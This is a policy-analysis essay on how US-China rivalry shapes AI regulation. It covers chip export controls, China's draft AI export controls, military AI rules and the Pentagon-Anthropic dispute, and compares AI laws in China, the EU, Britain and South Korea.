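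But those critics wanted to be tougher on China, so domestic pressure and rivalry between states overlap here. *JUST IN* (2026), from the office of Senator Jim Banks, reports that the Republican congressman Brian Mast said at an event in June that the United States was in an "indefinite race" with China. Mast had proposed a bill to give Congress oversight of chip exports, and Banks had proposed one to give American companies first refusal on scarce chips. Neither had become law by then, despite support from both parties, and Mast blamed a lack of understanding of AI in Congress. On chips, politicians use the race argument to demand more regulation. The administration that calls state safety laws burdensome now requires data centers in other countries to check who owns their customers.

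### China's replies

China's first responses to U.S. export controls concerned minerals. On December 2, 2024, BIS tightened its controls and added 140 companies to the Entity List, its trade blacklist, according to CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls*. China quickly restricted exports of critical minerals to American military users, The Asia Group's *Updated U.S. Export Controls on Advanced Chips Seek to Close Loopholes* (2024) reports.

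A clearer exchange came in autumn 2025. On September 29 BIS extended its blacklist to companies at least half owned by firms already on it. Ten days later China announced controls on rare earths, batteries and superhard materials. Some of the controls applied to goods that foreign companies made abroad with Chinese materials. Mayer Brown's *PRC Announces New Export Controls on Rare Earth and Battery Materials* (2025) reports that a commerce ministry spokesman presented them partly as a response to the American rule. The ministry also adopted a 50 percent ownership test and a presumption that license applications for exports to foreign militaries would be denied, according to White & Case's *China imposes extraterritorial jurisdiction and a 50% Rule for export controls*. Geopolitechs' *China's New Export Control Regulations* argues that American rules on foreign-made goods inspired China's.

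The order of events, the ministry's explanation and the copied design all point to rivalry as the cause. Few other cases in AI policy meet the tests for causation so well. Foreign Affairs' *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* predicts that such exchanges will escalate until a cornered China looks for leverage elsewhere, perhaps in the Taiwan Strait. This exchange eased instead, and showed that restrictions on a rival can also be traded. After Trump and Xi Jinping met in Busan, South Korea, each government suspended its new controls for a year, as Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One-Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion* explains.

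On October 16, 2026, China's commerce and science ministries published draft controls on 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI (Ministry of Commerce, 2026). Exporters had to register transfers of the listed technologies immediately, including those already under way, while the public had until November 15 to comment.

The draft bans 14 technologies from export and restricts the other 26. The banned ones include models trained on China's most sensitive data, software agents that serve its defense or critical infrastructure (Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026)) and AI that writes malicious code. According to Rong Zhihui (2026), writing in the Chinese magazine *Nanfengchuang*, the core technology of a large model falls under the restrictions if any of these is true:

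- training took at least 10²⁶ operations
- the model has at least 2 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training
- it ranks among the ten most capable models in the world.

American officials used the figure of 10²⁶ in Biden's order and California's SB 1047 to decide which developers must report on safety. Chinese officials chose the same figure to decide which technology may be exported.

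Technology that is already public is exempt. DeepSeek V4 Pro ranks in the top ten but is exempt because its weights are free to download, while Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 is restricted because it is closed and exceeds the size limit. Foreigners can also keep using restricted models through apps and websites. *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed their registration for open release and overseas licensing by October 22, six days after the announcement, so at least the first step was not much of an obstacle.

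The ministry gave safety as its first reason. Xie and Huang (2026) reported for Xinhua that it wanted to keep criminals and other dangerous groups from obtaining AI that writes malware, and to keep AI under human control. The ministry also said the controls were not aimed at any country, and the longer version of its answers from CCTV News (2026) added that all the major economies had such controls. Cui Fan, a trade professor quoted by Global Times, said more bluntly that some countries were restricting China's research while forcing it to hand over technology, and that updating the list would keep them from "cherry-picking" China's best work.

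Rong gives more weight to the case of Manus, which had developed an AI agent in China and moved its headquarters and key staff to Singapore in summer 2025. Meta agreed in December to buy the company for $2 billion to $2.5 billion. Chinese agencies began an investigation within two weeks and prohibited the purchase in April 2026, and Manus announced in August that the deal was over. The draft would let officials catch such a sale earlier. It responds to American companies buying what China has built, and cannot be a reply to the American rule of November, which came a month later. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) adds another motive, Beijing's worry about the hacking abilities of models like Anthropic's Mythos.

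### Slower access and faster substitution

China has about a seventh of America's AI computing power, and it would probably have more if its companies could buy chips freely. An AsiaOne report credits the chip controls with helping to keep Anthropic and OpenAI ahead, though Chinese companies are finding workarounds. Xi told the Politburo in April 2025 that China had to face up to its gaps in basic theory and core technology.

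Chhabra went further in his testimony, saying that the controls had "meaningfully constrained" Chinese AI. He said the best American chips were about four times as capable as the best Chinese ones, and that American companies probably produced a hundred times as many. Together, those figures imply a gap of 400 to 1. The Council on Foreign Relations put Huawei's computing power at about 4 percent of Nvidia's in 2026, which is still an enormous gap of 25 to 1. The figures cover different years, but Chhabra's estimate looks too high, and Anthropic gains if its Chinese competitors lack chips.

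Phenomenal World argues that the controls are at least as likely to have stimulated Chinese innovation as to have held it back. In its view, either the controls kept American chips from DeepSeek and the company showed with R1 that it did not need them, or DeepSeek got the chips anyway and the controls failed. But DeepSeek may have used American chips that the controls allowed. It reported training the model underlying R1 on H800s, which Nvidia had designed to fit the first version of the limits. If so, R1 shows what DeepSeek could do because of a gap in the 2022 rule, and is little evidence of the effect of the tighter limits that followed.

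Beijing's behavior is better evidence of substitution. After Washington reopened the H20 trade, Chinese officials pushed companies toward domestic chips and older hardware, although this left the companies with less computing power in the short run. A government that expects its rival to cut off supplies again has good reason to do this. Beijing's bans on buying Nvidia's chips also suggest that Chinese companies still preferred them, since the bans would otherwise have been unnecessary.

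It is hard to say how much of this the controls caused. China was already working toward self-sufficiency in chips during Trump's first term, years before October 2022. The controls gave Huawei a protected market and made the effort more urgent, but they also deprived Chinese factories of the best machines for making chips. Chhabra stresses that only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced of these machines, and China cannot legally buy them.

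Chip export controls can both set a country back and push it to build its own chip industry. Losing access to chips hurts at once, while building an industry takes many years. So far the loss seems larger than the gain.

### Military AI outside civilian law

Governments have written far fewer binding rules for their own military AI. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is the most comprehensive civilian law on AI, but Article 2 excludes systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes, whoever makes them. If a company sells the same system to civilians, the Act applies to that use.

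Other civilian rules have similar gaps. The Council of Europe's 2024 AI convention excludes national defense. Biden's 2023 executive order left military and intelligence AI to a separate memorandum. China's measures on generative AI apply to services offered to the public, so they do not cover systems that only the army uses.

The EU would very probably have excluded military systems from its AI Act even without rivalry over AI. The European Commission's first draft, in April 2021, already left them out, more than a year before ChatGPT was released. The official explanation is that EU treaties make national security the responsibility of each member state, and that international law is better suited to regulating warfare. Governments had closely guarded their control over national security long before anyone spoke of an AI race, though rivalry may have made them less willing to give it up.

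In the United States, the main rule is Pentagon Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons, which dates from 2012. The January 2023 version requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve each attack. A commander who chooses the area, time and kind of target may have exercised enough judgment even if the weapon then picks the specific target.

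The directive also requires realistic testing. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons twice, once before development and again before soldiers receive them. Some defensive systems are exempt, such as those that shoot down missiles that arrive too fast for a person to react. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the reviews if there is an urgent military need.

These rules constrain officers and contractors, and the Pentagon adopted them without waiting for China to do the same. But the Pentagon imposed them on itself and can change them without Congress. The waiver also lets it skip the reviews when a rival seems most threatening.

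### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Anthropic did not allow its models to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that choose and attack targets with no human involved. The company was otherwise an eager supplier, and its models were already running on classified networks.

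In an AI strategy issued in January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told officials to put permission for "any lawful use" into AI contracts. He argued that moving too slowly was a greater risk than imperfectly aligned AI, which applies the race argument to the military. When Anthropic would not drop its two conditions, Hegseth gave it until February 27 to agree. He threatened either to compel it under the Defense Production Act or to declare it a "supply-chain risk", a label meant for suppliers that an enemy might use for sabotage.

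Dario Amodei refused. He said current models were not reliable enough to control autonomous weapons, though he did not object to such weapons in principle. On the day of the deadline, Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the supply-chain label. OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon that night. It accepted the "lawful use" language but said the contract also reflected its own limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons.

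Anthropic sued, and on March 26 Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, suspended the government's measures. She found it likely that officials were punishing the company for criticizing them in public. On April 8 an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a parallel designation under a different law. Neither court had settled the main question, and the company and the government were still in conflict in June, when the Commerce Department briefly barred Anthropic's newest models.

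Hegseth's strategy shows that rivalry was part of the explanation, but rivalry doesn't explain everything that followed. A government thinking only of China would be unlikely to blacklist one of its best developers, especially one that had lobbied harder than most for chip controls. The Pentagon's stated objection was that a supplier should not decide how the military uses what it buys, and officials might have raised that objection against any supplier in any period. They also maintained that the uses Anthropic feared were either already illegal or covered by existing policy. If so, the two conditions would have restricted the military very little, and the dispute was mostly about who had the authority to impose them. The existing hostility between the White House and Anthropic probably made a compromise harder.

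### Autonomous weapons at the United Nations

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva for 13 years, under a convention that restricts particular conventional weapons. The convention works by consensus, so a single government can block a decision. On November 21, 2026, the governments agreed to begin developing international rules and gave experts two years to write a text. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) reports that they did not decide whether the text would be binding. The United States had proposed a five-year process ending in a nonbinding agreement. Russia has also resisted binding rules.

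China has sounded more favorable to a ban, but it defines the weapons so narrowly that a ban on them would barely restrict its army. In a 2018 paper for the talks, it described the weapons that concerned it as lethal, free of human control throughout their mission, impossible to switch off, indiscriminate in their effects, and able to learn in ways that exceed human expectations. Almost no general would want a weapon with all these traits. A drone that finds and kills its own targets but has an off switch would fall outside the definition.

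The three governments therefore defend similar freedoms in different ways. Their caution is clearly connected to rivalry, since each would be giving up a weapon that the others might secretly keep. Inspectors can count missiles, but a drone that needs human permission to attack may differ from one that does not by only a few lines of software. Still, the United States and Russia have long disliked binding limits on new weapons, and they would be wary of these limits even without recent advances in AI. The rivals could have blocked the Geneva decision and did not, which is some evidence that rivalry does not make all restraint impossible.

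### Limits on a rival and limits on oneself

Chip export controls and military AI rules suggest that states restrict what a rival can obtain more readily than what they can use themselves. Washington can stop a data center in Malaysia from serving a Chinese company once the computing work exceeds a fixed number of operations, but it has no comparable threshold for how much human judgment its own weapons need. Beijing's draft would ban exports of AI that writes malicious code but would not stop China's own security services from using it.

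Both sides have made exceptions. The United States sold H20s and then H200s to China, and it dropped the control on model weights. China exempted open models, which are some of its most capable. In these cases, one or both governments expected supplying the rival to bring sales, influence or a larger share of the world's users. Rivalry leads to export limits only when a government thinks denying something to the other side is worth more than supplying it.

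Governments have also sometimes limited themselves. The United States and China agreed in 2024 to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, and in November 2026 Trump and Xi extended the idea to military AI in general. Both countries also belong to a 1995 protocol that bans lasers designed to blind people permanently, which is part of the same convention as the talks on autonomous weapons. The nuclear and laser limits were easier to accept because no leader wants a machine to start a nuclear war, and armies could have used blinding lasers but had little need for them.

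Part of the difference between chip export controls and rules for military AI may have nothing to do with rivalry. An American president can impose export controls without asking Congress or another country, and most of the burden falls on foreigners and a few chip companies. A weapons treaty needs the agreement of many governments and gives each little assurance that the others will comply. Even two friendly countries would find export controls easier to adopt than a weapons treaty.

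A fairer test would be a limit that a government could adopt alone, that would put its own forces at some disadvantage, and that a rival could not match or verify. Directive 3000.09 comes closest, because its tests and reviews delay American weapons whatever China does. The Pentagon has kept some version of it since 2012, under presidents of both parties, but has never defined how much human judgment is "appropriate".

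## Comparison of countries: China, the European Union, Britain and South Korea

South Korea's parliament passed a general AI law almost unanimously in December 2024. Five months later, China's cabinet left a similar law out of its yearly plan. The European Union has had a general AI law since 2024 but has postponed parts of it, and Britain has none. All four governments face the contest between the United States and China, so it alone cannot explain why they chose differently.

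### The rules China has in force

China has separate rules for different technologies. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *AI's Great Power Paradox* lists rules on algorithms, deepfakes, generative AI and facial recognition, and describes them as sharing one priority, balancing economic development with social stability. The country's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, wrote most of these rules.

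China's measures on generative AI took effect on August 15, 2023. A company that offers a generative AI service to the public must use lawfully obtained training data, protect personal information and ensure that the output upholds "core socialist values". If the service could sway public opinion, the company must also pass a security assessment and register its algorithm. Because the measures cover only services for the public, a laboratory can train a frontier model without the regulator's permission.

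A technical standard from February 2024 explains how to pass. It lists 31 risks, from calls to overthrow the state to discrimination and leaks of trade secrets. The company must write at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90 percent of the answers in a sample must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95 percent of a set of forbidden questions. It may refuse no more than 5 percent of a second set, which includes questions about China's political system and history, so a company cannot pass by making its model refuse every question on a delicate subject. A revised version became a national standard in November 2025.

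Since September 2025, China has also required companies to label what their AI models produce. One label must be visible or audible, and a second goes in the file's metadata. Social media platforms check for the metadata label and mark posts as confirmed, possible or suspected AI content.

These rules put real duties on developers, but much of what they require is censorship, which the Communist Party would want even without an American rival. Their strictness is therefore a poor measure of how much safety Beijing would give up to keep pace with the United States.

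### The general law that Beijing put off

China's cabinet, the State Council, put a draft AI law on its legislative plan in 2023 and again in 2024. In its 2025 plan, published that May, it promised only to advance legislation for the "healthy development" of AI. Meanwhile, the regulator kept issuing narrower rules, and in October 2025 the legislature added a short article on AI to the Cybersecurity Law.

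Beijing gave no public reason for the change. Rivalry with the United States is a plausible one, since Trump had just repealed Biden's order and a broad new law might have looked like a handicap. But there are also good domestic reasons. A general law takes years to write and is hard to amend, while the regulator can change a measure in months. A law would also have to settle which ministry was in charge. The existing rules already gave officials control over public chatbots, which is probably what they cared about most.

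### Easing when behind, tightening when confident

Scott Singer and Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, offer a more general explanation in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (2025). They argue that Chinese leaders tighten control over AI when they feel confident about the country's technology and economy, and loosen it when they feel vulnerable. If this is right, rivalry does shape Chinese regulation, because leaders feel vulnerable when they think China is behind the United States.

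The dates of six decisions give a rough test. The third column is a judgment of China's position in AI at the time, and readers might judge it differently.

| Decision | Date | China's position | Change | Fits? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules on recommendation algorithms | December 2021 | Confident | Tighter | Yes |
| Rules on deepfakes | November 2022 | Anxious, weeks after the American chip limits | Tighter | No |
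| Draft measures on generative AI | April 2023 | Behind, with no equal to ChatGPT | Tighter | No |
| Final measures on generative AI | July 2023 | Still behind | Looser than the draft | Yes |
| Labeling rules | March 2025 | Confident after DeepSeek's R1 | Tighter | Yes |
| General AI law left off the plan | May 2025 | Confident after R1 | Looser | No |

Three of the six fit, as many as would be expected by chance. Officials prepare rules long before they issue them, so the date of the first draft may be a better guide to their mood. Three still fit by that measure. The deepfake rules now fit because the regulator drafted them in January 2022, before the chip limits, but the labeling rules no longer do because their draft dates from September 2024, before R1.

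Singer and Sheehan can account for the last row because they consider confidence in the economy as well as in technology. In 2025 China's leaders were pleased with the country's AI companies but worried about growth, so they had reasons both to tighten regulation and to ease it. This describes Beijing's position fairly, but it also makes the argument hard to refute, because either outcome fits when one kind of confidence is high and the other is low.

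China weakened its draft AI rules between April and July 2023. The draft made companies answerable for the accuracy of what their models wrote and gave them three months to retrain a model that produced forbidden content. The final text asked for "effective measures" to improve accuracy and dropped the deadline. Chinese models had not fallen noticeably further behind American ones in those three months, so the gap cannot explain the timing. But the economy had worsened, youth unemployment had reached a record, and companies had complained about the draft. The internet regulator, whose job is control, had published the draft alone. Seven agencies signed the final version, including the ministries for science and industry and the state planning commission, which are responsible for growth.

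Governments can also use strict rules to compete. Abiri cites the legal scholar Angela Zhang's argument that Beijing used its campaign against internet companies to push them toward core technologies such as AI and driverless cars. If she is right, classifying rules as "tighter" or "looser" misses part of the effect of rivalry, because a government that fears falling behind may crack down on food delivery apps to get their owners to invest in chips.

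### What the European Union postponed

The EU's AI Act bans some uses of AI. It requires measures such as testing and record-keeping for "high-risk" uses, like software that sorts job applications, and has a separate chapter for general-purpose models. On May 29, 2026, the EU's governments and parliament adopted an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing its research service updated in October 2026, gives the new dates.

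| Part of the Act | Original date | Current date | State in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First eight bans | February 2025 | Unchanged | In force |
| General-purpose models | August 2025 | Unchanged | In force |
| Machine-readable marks in AI output, for systems already on sale | August 2026 | December 2, 2026 | In force |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual images without consent or child abuse material | None | December 2, 2026 | In force |
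| A test site ("sandbox") for companies in every country | August 2026 | August 2027 | Postponed |
| High-risk uses such as hiring and credit | August 2026 | December 2027 | Postponed |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products | August 2027 | August 2028 | Postponed |

The omnibus also eases some duties for smaller organizations, according to ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the law professor Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act regulates too much, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" because they mostly delay the rules. She is right that nearly all the original duties remain in the text of the law. But a 16-month delay matters in a field where a lead lasts a few months, and companies may hope to use the time to win further cuts.

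In February 2025 the European Commission announced that it would withdraw a related proposal, the AI Liability Directive, and it later did so. The directive would have made it easier for people harmed by AI to win compensation.

Fear of falling behind also influences the politics of AI regulation in the European Union. Mario Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank, warned in a September 2024 report that Europe was losing ground to the United States and China in advanced technology, partly because of heavy regulation. European officials then began to talk about simplification and competitiveness. Europe has few frontier developers, so the fear is mostly of missing out on jobs, growth and profits from AI, and less of another power building superintelligence.

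The Commission also sought a delay because technical standards were not ready. Companies with high-risk systems can follow these standards to show that they comply with the Act. In May 2023 the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies to produce them by April 2025. The bodies missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management. The omnibus cites the missing standards as one reason for the new dates, and the delay would probably have happened even without competition from Chinese and American AI companies.

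### Washington and Europe's own companies

The Commission decided to drop the liability directive on the day of Vice President JD Vance's Paris speech against heavy regulation. The speech probably didn't cause the decision, which was part of a work program for 27 countries that takes weeks to prepare. The Commission said that governments were not close to agreeing on the directive. European leaders were also already moving toward the lighter regulation that Vance wanted. At the same summit, President Emmanuel Macron of France promised to "cut red tape on tech", according to USIP, an American institute for the study of conflict.

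European companies had been complaining for longer. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (Tran, 2026) cites a 2022 survey in which half of AI startups expected the AI Act to slow innovation in the EU, and 16 percent said they were considering giving up AI development or moving abroad. Companies facing a new law have a reason to say this, and few seem to have done either. But the complaints reached governments. In November 2023, more than a year before Vance's speech, France, Germany and Italy tried to replace binding rules for general-purpose models with codes of conduct, after lobbying by the French developer Mistral and the German developer Aleph Alpha.

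The pressure peaked in the summer of 2025.

- July 3: The heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in the Act.
- July 4: A Commission spokesman ruled out any pause.
- August 25: Trump threatened new tariffs and chip export limits against countries whose digital taxes and rules hurt American technology companies.
- September 16: Draghi called for a pause in the rules on high-risk systems.
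- November 19: The Commission proposed the delay.

The order of events fits either explanation, since both the companies and Washington had spoken before the Commission changed its mind. The Commission's choice of which rules to delay is better evidence. American developers such as OpenAI and Google had most to gain from weaker rules on general-purpose models, and the American government had objected to the EU's code of practice for those models. The Commission kept the dates for those rules but postponed the rules on high-risk systems, which burden European manufacturers, banks and employers that use AI in their products and offices. American companies sell such systems too, and it was easier to postpone rules that had not started than to suspend ones that had. Even so, the pattern suggests that Europe's own companies and the missing standards influenced the delay more than Washington did.

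It also counts against a simple version of the race argument. If Brussels had been trying to catch up with OpenAI and DeepSeek, it would probably have dropped the rules for frontier models first. Legislators also added a ninth ban to the eight listed on the European Commission's *AI Act* page, in the same law that gave companies more time.

The United States has had clearer success in influencing other digital rules. In a trade statement of November 2025, South Korea promised that its rules on online platforms would not discriminate against American companies. American threats seem to work best when they are tied to something specific that an ally needs, such as lower tariffs or access to chips, and Vance offered nothing like that in his speech.

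### Why Britain put international principles first

Britain has no law on the safety of frontier models. In a written answer to the House of Lords in September 2026, the government said that existing regulators oversee most AI "at the point of use", so the medical regulator deals with medical AI and the financial regulator with AI in banks. In its 2024 manifesto, Labour promised binding rules for the most powerful models, but the government had still not introduced them when Andy Burnham became prime minister in 2026.

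Burnham soon came under pressure to act. In September Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive law. That month more than 20 countries, including Germany, Canada and Ireland, backed a declaration led by Finland and Norway. *Burnham urged to back international call for tougher AI rules* (Wingate, 2026) reported that Britain had not signed the declaration, which called for human control of AI and mandatory requirements before release. On November 18 the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed ten gaps in British law. The government had no power to demand access to a model, make a developer report an incident, or stop a release.

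The government's reasons for waiting changed over the autumn. In September, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan (2026), wrote to the business committee that "the full range of potential interventions" remained under consideration. Days later, at the Labour conference, he said that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, because it lacked the power and data centers to build one and because its copyright law made it illegal to train a frontier language model. He said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". Breese (2026) reports in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that lawyers found his argument unconvincing. Copyright owners can sue a company that trains on unlicensed books, but the law does not ban training itself. Narayan also overlooked the harm that a model built abroad could do in Britain.

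When Parliament's Liaison Committee asked Burnham about an AI bill on November 30, he gave a different answer, indicating that common international principles should come before further national legislation, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). The AI Security Institute, the government's testing body, had just written to him to warn, with much uncertainty, that AI might advance faster than people's ability to control it. Burnham also said that developers themselves had told him governments needed to step in, according to the transcript in Byrne (2026), *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*.

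He proposed a "Manchester Compact", which he wants the G20 group of large economies to sign at a summit in November 2027, when Britain will hold the presidency. The Prime Minister's Office sets out four principles in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026).

- People can tell when an AI system is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
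- AI serves good purposes such as medicine and stays out of the hands of criminals and other bad actors.

The institute will publish proposed standards before the G20 meets in Miami, and Burnham offered the institute's expertise to other countries. He will chair a new Cabinet committee on AI. He has not said whether the compact would be binding or how anyone would enforce it, and there is no timetable for a British bill.

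The best argument for putting principles first is that most leading developers are in the United States and China. The business committee made this point too, though it still wanted legislation in Britain. The EU has shown that a government can regulate foreign models sold on its territory. But Britain is a smaller market, so a developer might respond to regulation by selling there later.

Britain also depends on American goodwill. Its institute tests new models because companies let it, and the committee warned that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access. Darren Jones, a former Cabinet minister, said this special access is partly why the government wants to stay "in lock step with the United States", according to Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*. He thought Britain could have signed the Finnish declaration anyway. His account suggests that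 the rivalry affects Britain indirectly, because the government does not want to annoy the United States, which thinks it is in a race with China.

Yet Burnham has not simply followed Washington. In September, Trump told the United Nations that the United States "totally rejects" any global scheme to control AI. A few hours later, Burnham told the same assembly that Britain would be an "honest broker". British officials have also threatened to legislate if developers are not open about new models. The institute's budget is about eight times that of its American counterpart, which gets roughly $10 million a year, according to ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

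The G20 works by consensus and includes the United States, China and Russia, so any of them could block the compact or strip it of substance. Burnham used Trump's word "guardrails" in his evidence so that everyone would be "talking the same language". He also accepted that governments might have to begin before the summit. If the G20 does not agree, Britain will have spent a year waiting for other countries before regulating, which is hard to distinguish in practice from delaying because of the race argument.

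### South Korea's law and its ambitions

South Korea passed its AI Framework Act on December 26, 2024, and it took effect on January 22, 2026. The country wants to be one of the world's top three AI powers, after the United States and China. Legislators reconciled this ambition with regulation by putting both in one law. Much of the Act promotes the AI industry by supporting data centers, training data and startups, and the rest regulates it.

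Companies must manage risks and provide human oversight where "high-impact" AI affects people's lives or rights, as in medical care, hiring and lending. They must also tell users when they are dealing with generative AI. Developers of the largest models have extra safety duties, and large foreign companies must appoint a representative in the country. The Act exempts AI used only for defense or national security.

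The largest fine under South Korea's law is 30 million won, about $20,000, while the EU can fine a company up to €35 million or 7 percent of its worldwide sales for breaking one of the AI Act's bans. Startups and some legislators still asked for a delay. The government kept the starting date but said it would impose no fines for at least a year. The EU also gave companies more time, but it did so by postponing its date, whereas Korean companies already have to comply with the law.

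Tran's swing-states paper attributes South Korea's behavior to its position between China and the United States. South Korea is the world's second-largest producer of semiconductors and is expected to make more than 60 percent of the world's memory chips in 2025. More than half of its chip exports went to China in 2024, while the United States guarantees its security. Siding wholly with either would be ruinous, so Seoul delays and hedges. After the United States imposed chip limits in 2022, Seoul obtained waivers that let Samsung and SK Hynix keep supplying American equipment to their factories in China.

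This explanation fits chips well and the AI law less well. Tran presents the Act as part of a hedge that deepened when Washington hinted, in mid-2025, that it might cancel the waivers. But parliament had passed the Act six months earlier, before DeepSeek released R1 and before Trump returned to office. Legislators had spent years merging rival bills, 19 of them in the end, and both main parties supported the result. They passed it less than two weeks after impeaching President Yoon Suk Yeol for declaring martial law, when the parties agreed on little else.

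South Korea's ambition to lead in AI grew afterwards, and Tran describes a fund of 100 trillion won, roughly $70 billion, meant to help Korean companies build their own models. The government did not repeal the Act to help them, and it had little reason to, since the rules were so mild.

### Institutions and swing states

Bradford, Li and Waxman's article *How Domestic Institutions Shape the Global Tech War* (2025) looks for an explanation within countries. Abiri cites it on how politicians tie the race argument to national security. The institutions that have to accept this argument differ from place to place. In China they are a few agencies, and the text of a rule can change in three months. In the EU they are the Commission, the Parliament and a majority of member governments. The AI Act took more than three years, and even the hurried omnibus took six months.

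Each government's AI rules also partly reflect the concerns of the institutions responsible for them. The EU treaties leave national security to the member states, so arguments in Brussels tend to be about markets and rights. China gave the lead on AI to an agency that polices the internet, and its rules are mostly about content.

Britain has no AI law because successive governments chose not to propose one. Dependence on American companies and a wish for investment are better explanations for this than the constitution. A prime minister with a large majority in the House of Commons can pass almost any bill, so if the constitution were decisive, Britain should have been the quickest of the four to legislate.

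Tran adds the idea of "technological swing states", which have real technical strength and ties to both powers but cannot impose rules on anyone. Tran examines South Korea, Singapore and India. Singapore works with each power on selected subjects and has made its voluntary AI framework a model for companies in the region. India used its 2023 G20 presidency to steer discussion toward development and inclusion.

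Nobody can fully explain how a large model reaches its answers, and the United States and China cannot readily verify each other's promises. Tran argues that this gives influence to countries whose tests and certificates others trust. Britain, which is not among the three cases, may be the best example. Its institute has unusual access to American models, and Burnham is offering that expertise to the G20 as a broker would. But China may not see Britain as neutral, because Britain is an American ally and relies on American companies.

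Tran sensibly calls the study an initial exploration and does not claim that the three countries set out to follow these strategies. Still, the theory has limited explanatory value, because if delay, alignment and mediation all count as swing-state behavior, almost any policy short of joining one side would fit. It also explains little about domestic safety rules. South Korea passed a law while Singapore relied on voluntary guidance, although both sit between the same two powers.

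### How much a handful of countries can establish

Rivalry does not always lead governments to drop safety rules. South Korea brought its AI law into force while trying to become the third AI power, and China began requiring labels on AI-generated content eight months after DeepSeek released R1. The EU's missing technical standards suggest that rules can also be delayed without rivalry.

These cases cannot show how large the effect of rivalry is. The countries differ in at least four ways that might affect how they regulate AI: how threatened they feel, how big their AI industries are, how their governments make law, and how much they depend on the United States. Even if each were a simple yes or no, there would be 16 possible combinations and only five cases, counting the United States. South Korea differs from Britain in several of these ways at once, so nobody can say which of them produced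 South Korea's AI law.

The countries also face the rivalry in different ways. China is one of the two rivals, along with the United States, while Britain, South Korea and the EU mostly watch, trade and adjust. Finding that the rivalry has no effect on regulation in South Korea would therefore not prove that it has none in China or the United States.

These governments also influence one another. Korean legislators studied the EU's law and borrowed its idea of stricter duties for riskier uses. European companies cite American deregulation when they ask for relief, and the same American administration is putting pressure on the EU, Britain and South Korea. As Lancieri and colleagues expected, the EU has not imposed its AI rules on the rest of the world, but a country can copy a rule without being forced to. When one government copies another, their similar laws are not independent and are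 closer to one piece of evidence than to two.

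## Comparisons of how American and Chinese documents describe AI risk

Rival states have a shared vocabulary for AI risks, or agree in words, when they use the same terms, whether or not they mean the same things by them. They agree in meaning if they apply the terms to the same cases, and in conduct if they give something up because of them. For example, the United States and China would agree in words if both said that AI must not help terrorists make biological weapons. They would agree in meaning if their experts tested the same model and both found it too dangerous, and in conduct if both countries then delayed such models.

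Researchers who compare documents can find shared wording fairly easily. They can find some shared meaning where the documents define their terms or give examples. They would have to look at what the governments did afterwards to learn whether they acted alike.

### A comparison of 44 documents

In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025), Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues compared 30 Chinese and 14 American documents in their original languages. They collected the documents in April 2024 and finished the analysis that June.

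1. They took government texts from an online database of digital policy and from a 2023 report by Concordia AI, a Beijing organization that works on AI safety. They added company white papers and papers on new models. They left out local laws, international declarations, court decisions and think-tank reports, but made an exception for two draft AI laws by Chinese scholars.
2. They went through each document line by line and marked the passages about a risk or a way of governing AI. This gave 430 passages, 241 of them Chinese and 189 American.
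3. They sorted the passages into eight kinds of risk and 13 ways of governing AI. The categories came from AGORA, an archive of AI rules at Georgetown University. AGORA labels whole documents, so they adapted its scheme to label single passages, and added one category for dangerous capabilities and another for using AI to improve safety.
4. Two of them rated the overlap in each category separately, then settled their disagreements by discussion. Overlap was strong if most of the material showed the same understanding, moderate if there were also important differences, and weak if most of the material differed in understanding or emphasis.

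| Overlap | Risks | Ways of governing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Too little transparency for users; unreliable systems | Using AI to improve safety; bringing companies, experts and the public together |
| Moderate | Failure in unusual conditions; bias; models that nobody can explain; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | New rules and institutions; technical measures such as labels on AI content; evaluations; adversarial testing; outside audits; licensing or registration |
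| Weak | Loss of privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure; limits on inputs such as chips and data; liability; pilot projects |

The documents agreed more about AI's risks than about how to govern it. Overlap was at least moderate for seven of the eight risks, but for only eight of the 13 governance approaches. The two approaches with strong overlap were consulting experts and using AI to find software flaws, which impose little burden and which no government objects to. Overlap was weak on liability, disclosure and limits on chips, which would burden companies much more.

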